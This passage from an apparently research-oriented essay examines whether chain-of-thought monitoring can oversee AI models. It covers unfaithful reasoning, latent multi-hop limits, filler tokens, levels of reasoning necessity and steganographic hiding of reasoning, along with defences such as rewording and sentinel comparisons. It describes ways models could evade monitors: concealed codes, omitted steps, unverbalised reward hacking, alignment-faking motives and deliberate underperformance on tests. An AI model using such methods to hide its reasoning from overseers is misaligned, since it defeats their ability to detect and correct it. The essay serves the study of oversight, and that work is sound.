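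The best-known reply to this pessimism is *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, in which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that the 2023 studies show much less than people conclude from them. Nobody knows how a model reaches a conclusion, he argues, so the experiments only check whether it used information that its reasoning leaves out. People leave out such information all the time, and we don't dismiss their explanations. On easy questions, a model doesn't need its written reasoning. He expects serious concealment only where training gives a model a reason to hide what it is thinking.

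The comparison with people helps his case less than it seems. To test whether employers discriminate, investigators send out matched applications and compare the results instead of relying on the reasons given for each decision. Arcuschin and colleagues did something close to this with models. Overseers can use the same method to look for biases, but it requires many similar decisions, so it doesn't help with a single dangerous action.

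Other researchers accept that the reasoning omits things and ask whether it still includes enough for monitoring. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) reports experiments suggesting that it might. Korbak said in a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, that reasoning may be faithful enough in many of the cases people care about.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) offers some support for the point about easy questions. The researchers told models "I think the answer is X", naming a wrong answer, on questions the models could otherwise get right. After its final stage of training, Tulu, an open model, gave the suggested answer on 90% of arithmetic questions and 96% of knowledge questions when it had to answer immediately. When it reasoned first, those rates fell to 1% and 65%. Working out a sum apparently protects the model from the suggestion,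 leaving little influence to mention, while recalling a fact protects it much less. A keyword search found no mention of the suggestion in the reasoning from 109 cases where Tulu or OLMo, another open model, reasoned first and still gave the suggested answer to a knowledge question.

Young reports that when Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make models exploit hints more to earn reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This counts against the reply, because gaming a reward is one of the behaviours that monitoring is supposed to catch, and the models had learned it in training.

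The other is Duzan and Stickland's result on exam questions, which came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. The models scored between 7% and 31% on these problems, and reasoning in writing improved their scores substantially, but the monitor almost never found the influence of the position in six of the seven models. An influence on the answer can be easy to use even when the question is hard, and a model can notice a pattern of positions without writing anything down. When Duzan and Stickland rewrote some of the details in the everyday choices so that a model had to connect several scattered facts to act on them, detection rose from 12% to 51%. The reply holds for dangerous reasoning only if that reasoning is itself too long to do without writing.

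## Must hard reasoning be written down?

Models leave some of the factors that decide their answers out of their written reasoning. Roger's weaker condition allows such omissions, as long as a model can't do an extremely hard task without relying on some written steps. To test this condition, researchers need to know how much a model can work out before it writes anything, and whether the steps it must write are the ones an overseer needs to see.

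### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues, a group of 41 researchers that includes Roger, give two reasons to expect that people can monitor models through their reasoning: models fail some tasks unless they write out their reasoning (necessity), and they tend to write down their plans even when they don't need to (propensity).

The argument from necessity is that some harmful acts require too many steps for a model to carry out without writing down its reasoning. A sophisticated cyberattack takes planning, and so does a model's attempt to copy itself out of its developer's computers unnoticed. Planning requires working memory, a place to keep intermediate results for later steps. For a long chain of steps, a transformer has to use its written text as that memory, and pretraining makes it likely that people can read the text. Korbak and colleagues call this the externalized reasoning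 property.

They acknowledge its limits. A model might write down only the harmless part of its reasoning, and the worst harms might not require difficult reasoning, particularly once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work. For example, a system that already has access to a company's bank account could empty it without much planning.

The evidence for propensity comes from what models have written. One model that fell for instructions planted on a web page wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Obeying a web page takes little reasoning, so the model could probably have left that sentence out. In his talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak said that models often can't keep information out of their reasoning even when told to.

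But a model's tendency to write its reasoning down can change. A penalty on long reasoning might teach a model to skip important steps, and a model with information about the monitor might stop writing down its plans. Korbak and colleagues don't know how much of monitoring's success so far comes from this tendency and how much from models needing to write their reasoning down. This matters because a lack of suspicious steps in the reasoning is good evidence of safety only where a model would have had to write such steps down.

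### The limits of a single pass

The strongest support for the necessity argument comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Brown-Cohen and colleagues summarize results that treat a forward pass as a circuit, a network of simple operations. For a transformer with a fixed number of layers, the circuit's depth either stays constant as the input gets longer or grows only with the logarithm of the input length, depending on the assumptions. The conjectured limits on planning with shallow circuits therefore apply to a single forward pass.

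The logarithm makes a longer prompt almost useless as a source of depth. For the largest Gemma 3 model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an upper bound of

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

serial operations in one pass over a text of T tokens. Doubling the text adds 20 operations. A text of 131,072 tokens allows only about 1% more depth than one of 1,024.

However, a network can sometimes recall an answer instead of computing it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have to limit circuit size in their analysis, because an enormous circuit could look up the correct output for every possible input. No network is large enough to do this in general, but a large one can memorize the answers to many questions that a person would have to work out.

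### Questions with two steps

Researchers measure what models can do in one pass by asking questions that combine two facts. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. If it must answer immediately, it has to find the age early enough for its later layers to look up the element.

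A correct answer doesn't prove that the model took both steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model might answer "United States" because her name and the country often appear together in its training text, or because the country is a common answer. They therefore removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

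*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a stricter test, in which researchers trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without writing out their reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one of the facts was real. They could not have memorized the combination, so models can take two steps without writing, though knowing both facts isn't enough to ensure it. According to a summary of earlier studies in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the network often finds the correct intermediate answer but doesn't use it in its higher layers.

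*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) measured how fast this ability declines as questions require more steps. It tested 15 open models, with reasoning switched off, on questions that chain together one to six real facts, such as "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" When the models had to recall the facts, three of the leading ones (versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) correctly answered between 37% and 64% of two-step questions and at most 12% of those with four or more steps. The researchers had checked that each model knew every fact involved.

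The same models did much better when the prompt stated the facts. The facts used invented names to prevent recall, and 16 other chains were mixed in as decoys. The models got at least 94% right for up to three steps. Kimi's accuracy then fell to 81% at four steps, 58% at five and 29% at six. Repeated lookups in the prompt seem easier within a pass than repeated recall.

Detkov and colleagues also gave the models a list of links among 50 to 60 labelled points and asked for a point exactly one, two or three links from a given start. The three models named a direct neighbour at least 99% of the time, but a point two links away only 9% to 40% of the time and a point three links away only 12% to 24% of the time. The three-link results are probably no better than guessing, because in random networks with an average of three links per point, roughly a quarter of the points lie three links from a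 given start.

Smaller models can fail even on very easy chains. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. They gave the models the birth years of three people, paired each person with someone else born in the same year, and asked when one of those other people was born. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing.

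These results suggest that the number of layers rarely limits a model's reasoning. Networks with dozens of layers fail after two or three unfamiliar steps, far fewer than their depth would allow in principle. This supports Roger's argument, because a plan to defeat humanity would contain many unfamiliar steps.

But the limit varies widely between models. On Redwood's questions, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions correctly, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. A developer therefore can't assume that a task that requires written reasoning from one model will require it from another. An uncertain estimate that GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a human about an hour without writing out its reasoning also supports this conclusion.

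### Tokens without content

A model might also use extra tokens to compute without writing any reasoning in them. In 2022 and 2023, Wei's and Lanham's teams found that rows of dots did not noticeably improve the accuracy of the models they tested. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, write that Pfau and colleagues got a benefit from such filler in 2024, but only on tasks that split into parallel parts and only after training a model to use it. Some recent models benefit without that training.

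Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models on multiplying four-digit numbers and on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations. The models saw ten solved examples and had to answer immediately. In the filler condition, the numbers from 1 to 100 appeared before every answer, both in the examples and in the test. The filler was the same for every problem, so it carried no information about any particular one. The table shows accuracy for six of the models.

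| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.2% to 69.6% in both conditions | no clear change |
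| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 apparently gained 30 points on the arithmetic. But outsiders can't insert text into the answers of that model or either GPT model in the study, and Baherwani and colleagues warn that this may have distorted which answers they counted. They also couldn't control how each provider ran its models. Even with those reservations, GPT-5.5's score without filler may be the most striking result for oversight. GPT-5.2 got only 23.2% on the same arithmetic, so a task that one model can barely do without writing may be trivial for a later one.

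Filler tokens let a model do more computation in parallel but hardly any more in sequence. Each filler token has its own column of layers, and the network can work in many columns at once, but a token whose content is fixed can't carry a result back to the lowest layers. Multiplication suits this arrangement because the network can compute all 16 products of single digits at the same time and then add them up. Filler helps little with a plan in which each step depends on the one before.

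When filler helps, the model may not be using it to work on the problem. The kinds of filler that most harmed Qwen3-235B's multiplication when it saw no examples helped it most when it saw five or ten. In one test without examples, filler still helped after the researchers had stopped the model from using the question while processing the filler, so the benefit couldn't have come from calculations about the problem at that stage.

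Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether filler helps a model do hidden work on a second goal. They told Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to write "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product was odd. With filler, the model followed the rule in 44.5% of the cases where the rule applied, compared with 33.5% without filler, and it multiplied just as accurately. But this rule can be applied without multiplying, because a product is odd only if both numbers end in an odd digit. When the rule depended on a remainder after dividing by 3 or 7, filler made no significant difference.

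Reinforcement learning didn't strengthen the effect either. It made Qwen3-235B strongly favor some kinds of filler over others, but using filler brought no lasting gain. So far, filler modestly increases what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and it helps much less than written reasoning does on the same problems.

### Four levels of necessity

Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that models struggle to evade a monitor when they need written reasoning to do the task. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) argue that checking whether a task requires written reasoning is too coarse a test, because a model may need the reasoning for the task as a whole but not for the part that the monitor is looking for.

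They distinguish four levels, each including the conditions of the levels below it. The "property" in the table is whatever the monitor has to detect, and the examples involve a hypothetical model that cheats on a programming task.

| Level | What the model needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It may not need written reasoning at all | The task is easy, and so is the cheat, such as copying the expected test results into the program |
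| 1 | Written reasoning to reach the answer | The model has to reason to discover that it can't solve the task, but can then choose a simple cheat in one pass |
| 2 | Written reasoning to process the property | Thoughts of cheating colour the work on the task, but the model never devotes a pass to them |
| 3 | At least m consecutive forward passes devoted mainly to the property | The cheat itself takes long planning |

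A model diagnosing a patient might have to convert laboratory values into familiar units before it can reach an answer. If it can then take the patient's age into account in one pass, the influence of age is at level 1. If age slightly biases many steps of the diagnosis, its influence is at level 2. At level 3, the model would need many consecutive passes to take age into account.

### Measuring an influence on necessary reasoning

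To test the lower levels, Bürger and colleagues remove one fact from a prompt and see how often the model still gives a particular answer. They write p₁₁ for the probability of that answer when the fact is present and the model reasons in writing, and p₀₁ for the probability when the fact is missing but the model still reasons. From these they calculate

R = max(0, p₁₁ − p₀₁) / p₁₁

R is a lower bound on the share of the answers that the fact influenced. This holds if the model could reach the answer without the fact's help no more often than it did when the fact was missing. The true share may be larger. Suppose a laboratory value always leads the model to the right diagnosis, but the model would reach that diagnosis from other evidence half the time if the value were missing. R is then 0.5, even if the model relied on the value every time.

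Another language model then judges how often the reasoning actually uses the fact. Repeating it in an opening summary of the patient doesn't count. The monitorability score is

min(1, articulation rate / R)

where the articulation rate is the share of the chosen answers whose reasoning uses the fact. A score below 1 means that the reasoning cites the fact less often than the fact must have mattered.

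If p₁₁ = 0.5, p₀₁ = 0.4 and the articulation rate is 0.02, then R = (0.5 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 0.2, and the score is 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.1. In 1,000 attempts with the fact present, the model gives the answer 500 times. At least 100 of those answers depend on the fact, but the reasoning uses it in only 10.

Bürger and colleagues counted a case only if the fact raised the probability of the answer by more than 0.08, because the score is unreliable for smaller effects. For level 1, they also required that the model give the answer less than 1% of the time when it had to respond without reasoning. This rules out the usual explanation for unfaithful reasoning, that the model had already chosen its answer and was only justifying it.

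The score doesn't penalize false positives, so a model that cited every fact in the prompt as a reason would score 1. It also relies on the assumption that any fact with a sizeable effect is a key factor, though a fact might just tip many close decisions. And it describes only a large set of responses as a whole, because the method can't identify which individual answers the fact influenced.

### Failures in medical diagnosis

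The main results come from Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. In one task, it had to choose among ten thyroid conditions from 22 facts about a patient. For each comparison, the researchers sampled up to 2,000 responses, using half to select cases and half to calculate the score. Using the same responses for both would have made the scores look worse than they were.

The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers for which the model needed its reasoning. A sentence about whether there was a query over thyroxine use (thyroxine is a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never used either fact, so both scores were close to zero. In a second task with 48 possible illnesses, the scores for the patient's age and sex were also well below 1. The judge seems reliable enough to support these results, since it agreed with human labels 93% to 95% of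 the time.

An overseer might not find the two omissions equally worrying. Normal laboratory values can differ between men and women, and one explanation Bürger and colleagues suggest is that a model could apply the correct range without writing down why. The thyroxine result is odder, because the sentence made the correct diagnosis more likely even though, in the sample cases they print, it says there is no such query. This may be closer to sensitivity to the prompt than to an unstated reason, although the researchers required an effect in more than five patients.

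They then tested whether the model could have added these influences at the last moment. To find the point where the model had settled on its answer in responses written without the fact, they interrupted it at 20 places and made it respond. At that point, they inserted the fact into the prompt but left the written reasoning and its internal numbers unchanged. This gave the model a single forward pass in which to use the fact.

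In this test, the patient's sex had only about 7% of its total effect, and the thyroxine sentence had about 14%. Most of the influence must therefore have come through the reasoning process, which puts these failures at level 2. The percentages are rough because the test covered one diagnosis and only 13 or 14 patients for each fact. But even if the true figures were several times higher, most of each effect would still depend on the reasoning.

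### Why these failures do not refute Roger

Bürger and colleagues studied only benign behaviour. Their largest model had 31 billion parameters, because larger ones would have cost too much to test. Larger models might cite such influences more often, or they might need less written reasoning.

More importantly, Roger's claim concerns level 3, and none of the failures was at that level. He argued that an effective plan to defeat humanity takes more than 2,000 serial steps. To produce such a plan, a model has to reason about it at length, rather than let a preference slightly influence its work on something else. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work at level 3 when m is large enough, unless training has pushed the model to hide its reasoning, the model has very good control over what it writes, or the text has become illegible. They know of only two earlier experiments in which models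 demonstrably needed their reasoning, and monitors did perfectly or almost perfectly in both. They think one of these very likely reached level 3.

Level 3 is also a little easier to satisfy than Roger's condition, because it is based on the number of forward passes, while his is based on the number of serial steps. A model could use 50 passes to reason about a hidden topic while writing unrelated words, as the filler experiments suggest on a small scale. If those words carried no results from one pass to the next, the hidden reasoning would have hardly more serial steps than a single pass. To carry out a plan that needed all 50 passes in sequence, the model would have to write its intermediate results into the text, in plain language or in some other form.

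The findings are a bigger problem for an overseer who wants to know why a model did something. Bürger and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that has to reason carefully about whether a request is harmful. It knows that it is in training and wants to keep its present values, and this tips its judgment towards complying. The written reasoning would discuss the request at length without mentioning training. Roger expected the reasoning behind such a motive to be too long for one pass, but once a model has the motive, it may not need to repeat that reasoning. Bürger and colleagues leave measuring which level real deception would reach to future work.

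## Can the text carry hidden messages?

A model that needs written steps to do a task might still write some of them in a form that people don't notice. If it could do this reliably, a monitor could read every word of a dangerous plan and see only harmless text. Roger kept Lanham's requirement that the text contain no hidden messages, and *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications* lists ways to deal with such messages among the research directions he considered neglected.

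### What counts as hidden

Steganography means sending a message inside text or images that don't seem to contain one. Encryption hides a message's content but not its existence. A model that hides information in its reasoning is both sender and receiver, because an earlier forward pass encodes the information in the wording and a later one uses it.

Suppose a model comparing two suppliers has noticed that one of them is likely to go bankrupt. If it omits this, no reader could find it in the text. If it writes that the supplier "may not suit us in the long run", the wording is vague, but an attentive reader could ask why. A made-up abbreviation would puzzle readers, but they would know that they had missed something. With steganography, the text looks like an ordinary price comparison, but its wording also encodes the likely bankruptcy for the model's later passes to use.

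Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, draw a further distinction between steganographic messaging, in which a model hides information it already has, and steganographic reasoning, in which it works through a problem in the hidden text. When reasoning this way, the model reads back each hidden result to compute the next, while the visible text seems to be about something else. Steganographic reasoning is the greater threat to Roger's argument, because it would give a model as many hidden serial steps as open reasoning does.

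A model could hide messages in its text without intending to. In *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Ray (2022) stressed that the system need not be deceptive or have any idea of what a reader thinks. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, give the example of CycleGAN, an image network trained to turn one kind of image into another and back again. It learned to hide details in the converted image that helped it restore the original, simply because training rewarded accurate restoration.

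### Why training might reward it

Ray's argument starts from the many ways to say nearly the same thing. Roger and Greenblatt's measurements give an idea of how much freedom this leaves. Llama 2's answers averaged about 1,270 characters and contained about 780 bits of choice, equivalent to the outcomes of 780 coin tosses. This figure includes choices about content as well as wording.

Ray then imagines a training process that samples many chains of thought, keeps the successful ones and trains the model on them. At first, the model chooses between equivalent wordings at random. Some choices happen to coincide with information that is useful at a later step, and the chains of thought that contain them succeed slightly more often. Training makes those choices more likely. After many rounds, the model may be using a code that nobody designed and readers have no reason to look for.

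According to Roger, the writer Gwern made a similar argument in a comment. People who assemble a dataset can leave clues to the right labels without noticing, and a network can learn to use them. Human ratings could introduce unnoticed clues into a model's reasoning in the same way, because people who reward an answer they like also reward whatever wording helped produce it.

Commenters on Ray's post raised two objections. The first concerned the penalty that developers often apply when a model's token probabilities move away from those of the original model. Ray had suggested that a code could avoid this penalty by using only choices that don't change the meaning, but the penalty depends on the probabilities of words, regardless of meaning. If the original model used each of two phrases half the time and the new one always picks the same one, the penalty is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. If the original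 used that phrase only once in a hundred times, the penalty is about 6.6 bits. Ray agreed that any change is penalized, but expected hidden information to collect where the penalty is smallest, in choices the original model was undecided about. Developers would then struggle to distinguish it from the changes that come with any improvement. The commenter thought training would change the text's content more easily than its wording.

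The second objection was that a model gains little by encoding information it could write openly, because its later passes can use a plain statement at least as easily as a coded one. A reward for correct answers alone therefore gives hidden text no obvious advantage, and something else has to discourage open writing. Roger and Greenblatt mention penalties for long reasoning and for steps that don't match what users expect. Penalizing bad thoughts can also cause concealment, but that is a separate subject.

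The same commenter thought the incentive to hide messages was stronger in systems where a later call can't see everything an earlier one saw. A model that reads a passage and writes notes for a later call may benefit from packing extra information into the notes. Factored cognition could have this problem too, because a call that writes subquestions might pass along the original question, which the next call isn't supposed to see. Dividing up the work makes hidden messages harder to coordinate, as *A Concrete Roadmap* argued, but can also make them more useful, at least if developers train the whole system on its final results.

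Roger countered that models trained only on human text would not hide crucial information. People almost never write down intermediate steps in a hidden form for their own later use, so a model that imitates them has very few examples to learn from. But he expected training on human ratings to remove this protection, and thought that even training on text from models trained that way could do so. Reinforcement learning can also reward behaviour that is rare in human text, much as AlphaGo learned to play better than the people whose games it had studied.

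All reasoning models go through reinforcement learning, so the counter-claim no longer covers the models that most need oversight. It does suggest that these models start reinforcement learning without a hidden code, and that one would have to arise by chance during that training.

### Rewording the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues tested for hidden information by rewording a model's reasoning, and found almost no loss of accuracy. Roger and Greenblatt later proposed using rewording as a defence. A second, trusted model would reword each part of the reasoning, keeping its meaning, before the first model continued from it. Doing this at many points would limit how much hidden information could pass from one part to the next.

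Models of the time weren't good enough at steganography to test the defence, so the researchers wrote programs that hid messages for them, some of which used language models. The test had four steps:

1. A program answers a question and hides a random string of bits in its answer.
2. A weaker language model, GPT-3.5, rewords the answer. It has to be weak enough that it can't read the hidden message and preserve it.
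3. A decoder that knows how the program works tries to recover the bits.
4. A judge compares the quality of the answers before and after rewording.

On general requests and algebra problems, rewording almost always reduced the hidden information to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Three bits are enough to pick one of eight possibilities. A chain of thought with 4,000 tokens, at four characters per token, is about 16 kilobytes and could still carry about 48 hidden bits, which is very little for planning anything complicated.

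Rewording barely affected the quality of the algebra answers but lowered the score on general requests by 8%. At 2023 prices and speeds, rewording would have added about 5% to the cost of running GPT-4 and 50% to the waiting time. It also becomes harder as the gap between the two models grows, because a weak model may not understand a complicated program well enough to reword it without breaking it. The estimate of 3 bits also assumes that the researchers' programs hid information at least as well as a model would, and Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge that advanced models might find better ways to hide it.

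In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*, Roger (2025) again tested for hidden information by rewording a model's reasoning, this time with an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model that depends on such information should do worse when it has to use the reworded version.

Rewording the text while a model is still writing can distract it. In an exploratory experiment, just asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks reduced its accuracy on maths problems by 7%. Roger therefore collected 10,000 pieces of reasoning that had led to correct maths answers and had another model reword them. He then trained two copies of the base model (the network before it learned to reason at length), one on the originals and one on the reworded versions. The two copies had very similar accuracy on the MATH test. Copies trained without reasoning, or trained to count to 3,000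 before answering, did poorly, so the content of the reasoning clearly helped.

A fall in accuracy would have shown that rewording removed or damaged something useful, but not necessarily a hidden message. The second model might have dropped a legitimate step or written in a style that was harder to learn. Accuracy did fall slightly when Roger had the reasoning reworded in separate chunks, which made its style less consistent.

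Accuracy did not fall, which is good evidence that the model did not need a code for these maths problems, as long as rewording would have destroyed it. But some codes may survive rewording. A code might also have helped the original model learn and then become unnecessary. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that the base model may also have failed to learn the code from the examples, in which case removing it would make no difference. Accuracy in maths also would not reveal a message about something else.

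The result is still evidence against the idea that English is so inefficient that even mild pressure to be brief would make models hide their reasoning. Stricter length limits might change the result.

### Comparing two readers

The classical way to detect steganography is to compare a suspicious text with a sample of texts known to contain no hidden messages. This is circular for a model's reasoning, because developers would need to know which texts had none before they could collect the sample. Normal reasoning also varies a lot between models, and strange wording can be a harmless product of training.

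Anwar and colleagues look at what different readers can do with the text. The receiver is the model that may know the code, usually the one that wrote the reasoning. The sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know it. Both attempt the same task with and without the text, answering immediately each time. If U is the best average score each can achieve, then

I_rec = U_rec(with text) − U_rec(without text)

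I_sen = U_sen(with text) − U_sen(without text)

steganographic gap = I_rec − I_sen

normalized gap = 1 − I_sen / I_rec

Suppose both models get 50% of the answers right without the text. With it, the receiver gets 90% and the sentinel 60%. The text raises the receiver's accuracy by 40 points and the sentinel's by 10, so the gap is 30 points. The normalized gap is 1 − 10/40 = 0.75, which means the sentinel misses three-quarters of the benefit the receiver gets.

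To check the measure, Anwar and colleagues trained models to track a coin through a series of flips, using private code words for its state. Reading its own reasoning raised one model's score by 0.52. Reading the same reasoning raised the score of a sentinel that knew part of the code by 0.37, which gives a normalized gap of 1 − 0.37/0.52 ≈ 0.29. The gap was 0.92 with a sentinel that knew none of the code words, and about zero when the same model filled both roles.

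The measure also distinguishes hidden signals from ones that anyone can read. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications in a positive or negative tone depending on the applicant's nationality. The summaries helped the sentinel predict the loan decision at least as much as they helped the receiver, so there was no positive gap. That is the right result for a test of steganography, since anyone could notice the tone. An overseer would still object to the discrimination, so the lack of a positive gap doesn't mean that the text is harmless.

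The choice of task can change the result. When the researchers scrambled the words in some reasoning but left the numbers alone, they found almost no gap on the task of answering a maths problem, but a large gap on the task of judging whether the same reasoning mentioned being tested. Information that makes no difference to the chosen task won't show up, so a developer has to guess what a model might be hiding. The developer also needs correct answers to score the task.

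The result also depends on the sentinel. A much weaker sentinel sometimes gained more from the text than the receiver did because it started from a lower score, and this could mask a code. If the developers don't bring out the sentinel's full ability, they may see a gap even when the text hides nothing. A receiver that recognizes the test could also do badly on purpose, which would remove the gap.

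Anwar and colleagues used the measure to improve on rewording, by training a small model to reword the coin-tracking texts so that the gap shrank while the receiver's answers stayed the same. This nearly eliminated the gap, mainly by making the hidden content readable to the sentinel. Reading a hidden message is more useful to an overseer than destroying it unread, but so far the method has worked only on this toy task.

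### How well models control their reasoning

According to Schulz and colleagues, nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. They offer three possible explanations: current training puts little direct pressure on models to hide their reasoning, models can't control their reasoning well enough, or the skill is hard to learn.

The strongest evidence on whether models can control their written reasoning comes from OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026). The company gave 13 reasoning models more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem from an established benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain words or add a given word to every sentence. The frontier models followed these instructions 0.1% to 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in their reasoning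 that they were breaking the instruction, and then kept breaking it.

Larger models had somewhat more control, but control declined when models reasoned for longer. It also fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning in one small open model, OLMo-3-7B. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance slightly.

OpenAI calls its tasks a proxy because it gave models harmless instructions and did not study models that wanted to evade a monitor. A model that can't keep to lowercase letters probably can't devise and use a hidden code on purpose. However, the kind of code Ray described would come from training and not require deliberate control, so these results are much less informative about it.

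The scores may also understate what models can do. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, found that models often fail because they can't get past their habitual opening words. When two open models were given help with the opening and examples to follow, their average compliance rose by 34 and 41 percentage points. Most of the improvement was in adding to the reasoning or changing its style. Leaving information out seems to be a separate ability, and models that were better at it were sometimes harder to monitor. An average score could therefore hide a change in this ability, which matters most for oversight.

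Training can also improve a model's control over its written reasoning. Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) found in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* that teaching a model this control made it harder to monitor, even though the training included no examples of evasion. Hidden tasks that required written reasoning remained easier to detect.

### What models can learn when trained to hide

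In 2023, Roger and Greenblatt trained GPT-3.5 to hide one intermediate result in ordinary-looking text. The model had to work out a user's politics from indirect clues and give an answer the user would agree with. It matched the user's views 54% of the time when it answered directly and 80% of the time when it could use the hidden result. Ordinary-looking text with no hidden information didn't help. Even with 2,000 worked examples, the model failed to learn the skill properly in two of six training runs.

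This needed only one hidden step. Schulz and colleagues tried to teach models longer chains, in which each step depends on the one before, using examples to imitate, reinforcement learning and training on worked solutions. Models' poor control of their reasoning could have obscured this skill, so the researchers turned the reasoning off and had models hide the work in their answers. Models readily learned to hide information they had been given, and to reason openly in an unreadable format. For most tasks, they learned to combine the two only from worked solutions. When they succeeded, they needed between 2.4 and 20 times as many training steps as they did to hide a given message, and some models never learned it within the limits of the experiment.

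When models failed, they got the first few hidden steps right and then did no better than chance. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out the first steps inside a forward pass and wrote down the results, but didn't use the hidden text to go further. They suggest that reading the previous result, computing the next one, hiding it and continuing an unrelated text is too much for one pass, but they haven't tested this explanation.

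Models may also find it difficult to reason in openly coded text. Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026), in *All Code, No Thought*, suggest that this may be an ineffective way for current models to evade monitoring.

Schulz and colleagues found one exception, a narrow task that made hiding information unusually convenient. On this task, models learned steganographic reasoning by all three methods. GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine models to learn it from examples alone. Its accuracy on the hidden problem was 92%, compared with 46% when it had to answer without reasoning. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final hidden answer, a model with 397 billion parameters also succeeded, while one with 35 billion stayed at chance.

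The researchers in these experiments supplied the hidden problem and trained or asked the models to conceal their work, so the results are better evidence of what models can learn than of what they do unprompted. The hidden problems were also much simpler than a plan to escape from a developer's computers. But Schulz and colleagues applied their strongest training methods mostly to small and mid-sized models, and tested the leading ones only by giving them examples. In each setting, the more capable model was the one that learned to reason in hidden text, so this may become easier as models improve.

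## Does the reasoning stay in human language?

A monitor can fail even when a model hides nothing, because the model's reasoning may no longer be in a language the monitor understands. Legibility, the condition that reasoning stays in language people can understand, can fail in two ways. The text can drift from ordinary language as words take on new meanings or the grammar breaks down. Or the model can stop reasoning in text and use the network's internal numbers instead.

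When a model's written reasoning drifts from ordinary usage, a reader may still be able to work out what it means. Someone who has read enough examples can learn that a model writes "watchers" for whoever might be checking its work. If the model instead passes lists of numbers from step to step, the reader depends entirely on tools that translate them.

### The predictions of 2022 and 2023

Commenters on Lanham's post anticipated both problems. One thought that written reasoning carries a "legibility penalty", because many decisions are easier to make than to explain. An experienced buyer, for example, might distrust a supplier because of dozens of faint cues that would take pages to explain. A system that has to explain every decision could then lose to one that doesn't. The commenter expected a smaller penalty in mathematical proofs and programming, where people can trust a result without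 knowing the hunches behind it.

The same commenter predicted that models' reasoning would drift away from human language. If developers train a model on whether its conclusions are correct, it does better by packing more information into each token than people do, and by expressing things people don't normally say, such as the many vague correlations it has learned. Developers could penalize text that differs from human language, but the commenter thought this might preserve only the appearance of human reasoning.

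Another commenter agreed, arguing from the history of AI that readable components such as chain of thought can give a slight advantage at the frontier, but that a bigger network trained end to end does better in the long run. The commenter hoped that legible work might be enough to transform the economy, since so much of it now happens online. A fusion reactor controller would perform much worse if it had to explain itself in English, the commenter said, but AI's successes hadn't been in physical control.

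Roger, by contrast, expected models to keep reasoning in English, because they learn to reason from human text and reinforcement learning was probably too weak to produce a better encoding. He added that a model can process its own sentences with almost no extra difficulty because they resemble its training data.

The disagreement was therefore about how much reinforcement learning could do. Developers have since made it a much larger part of training, so reasoning models are a test of both predictions. A reader commenting on *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications* suggested measuring the result by having a different model take over the text partway through and try to finish the task. If it does worse than the original model, the text may contain something that only the original can use. Some later experiments use a similar method.

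### Odd words and unreadable passages

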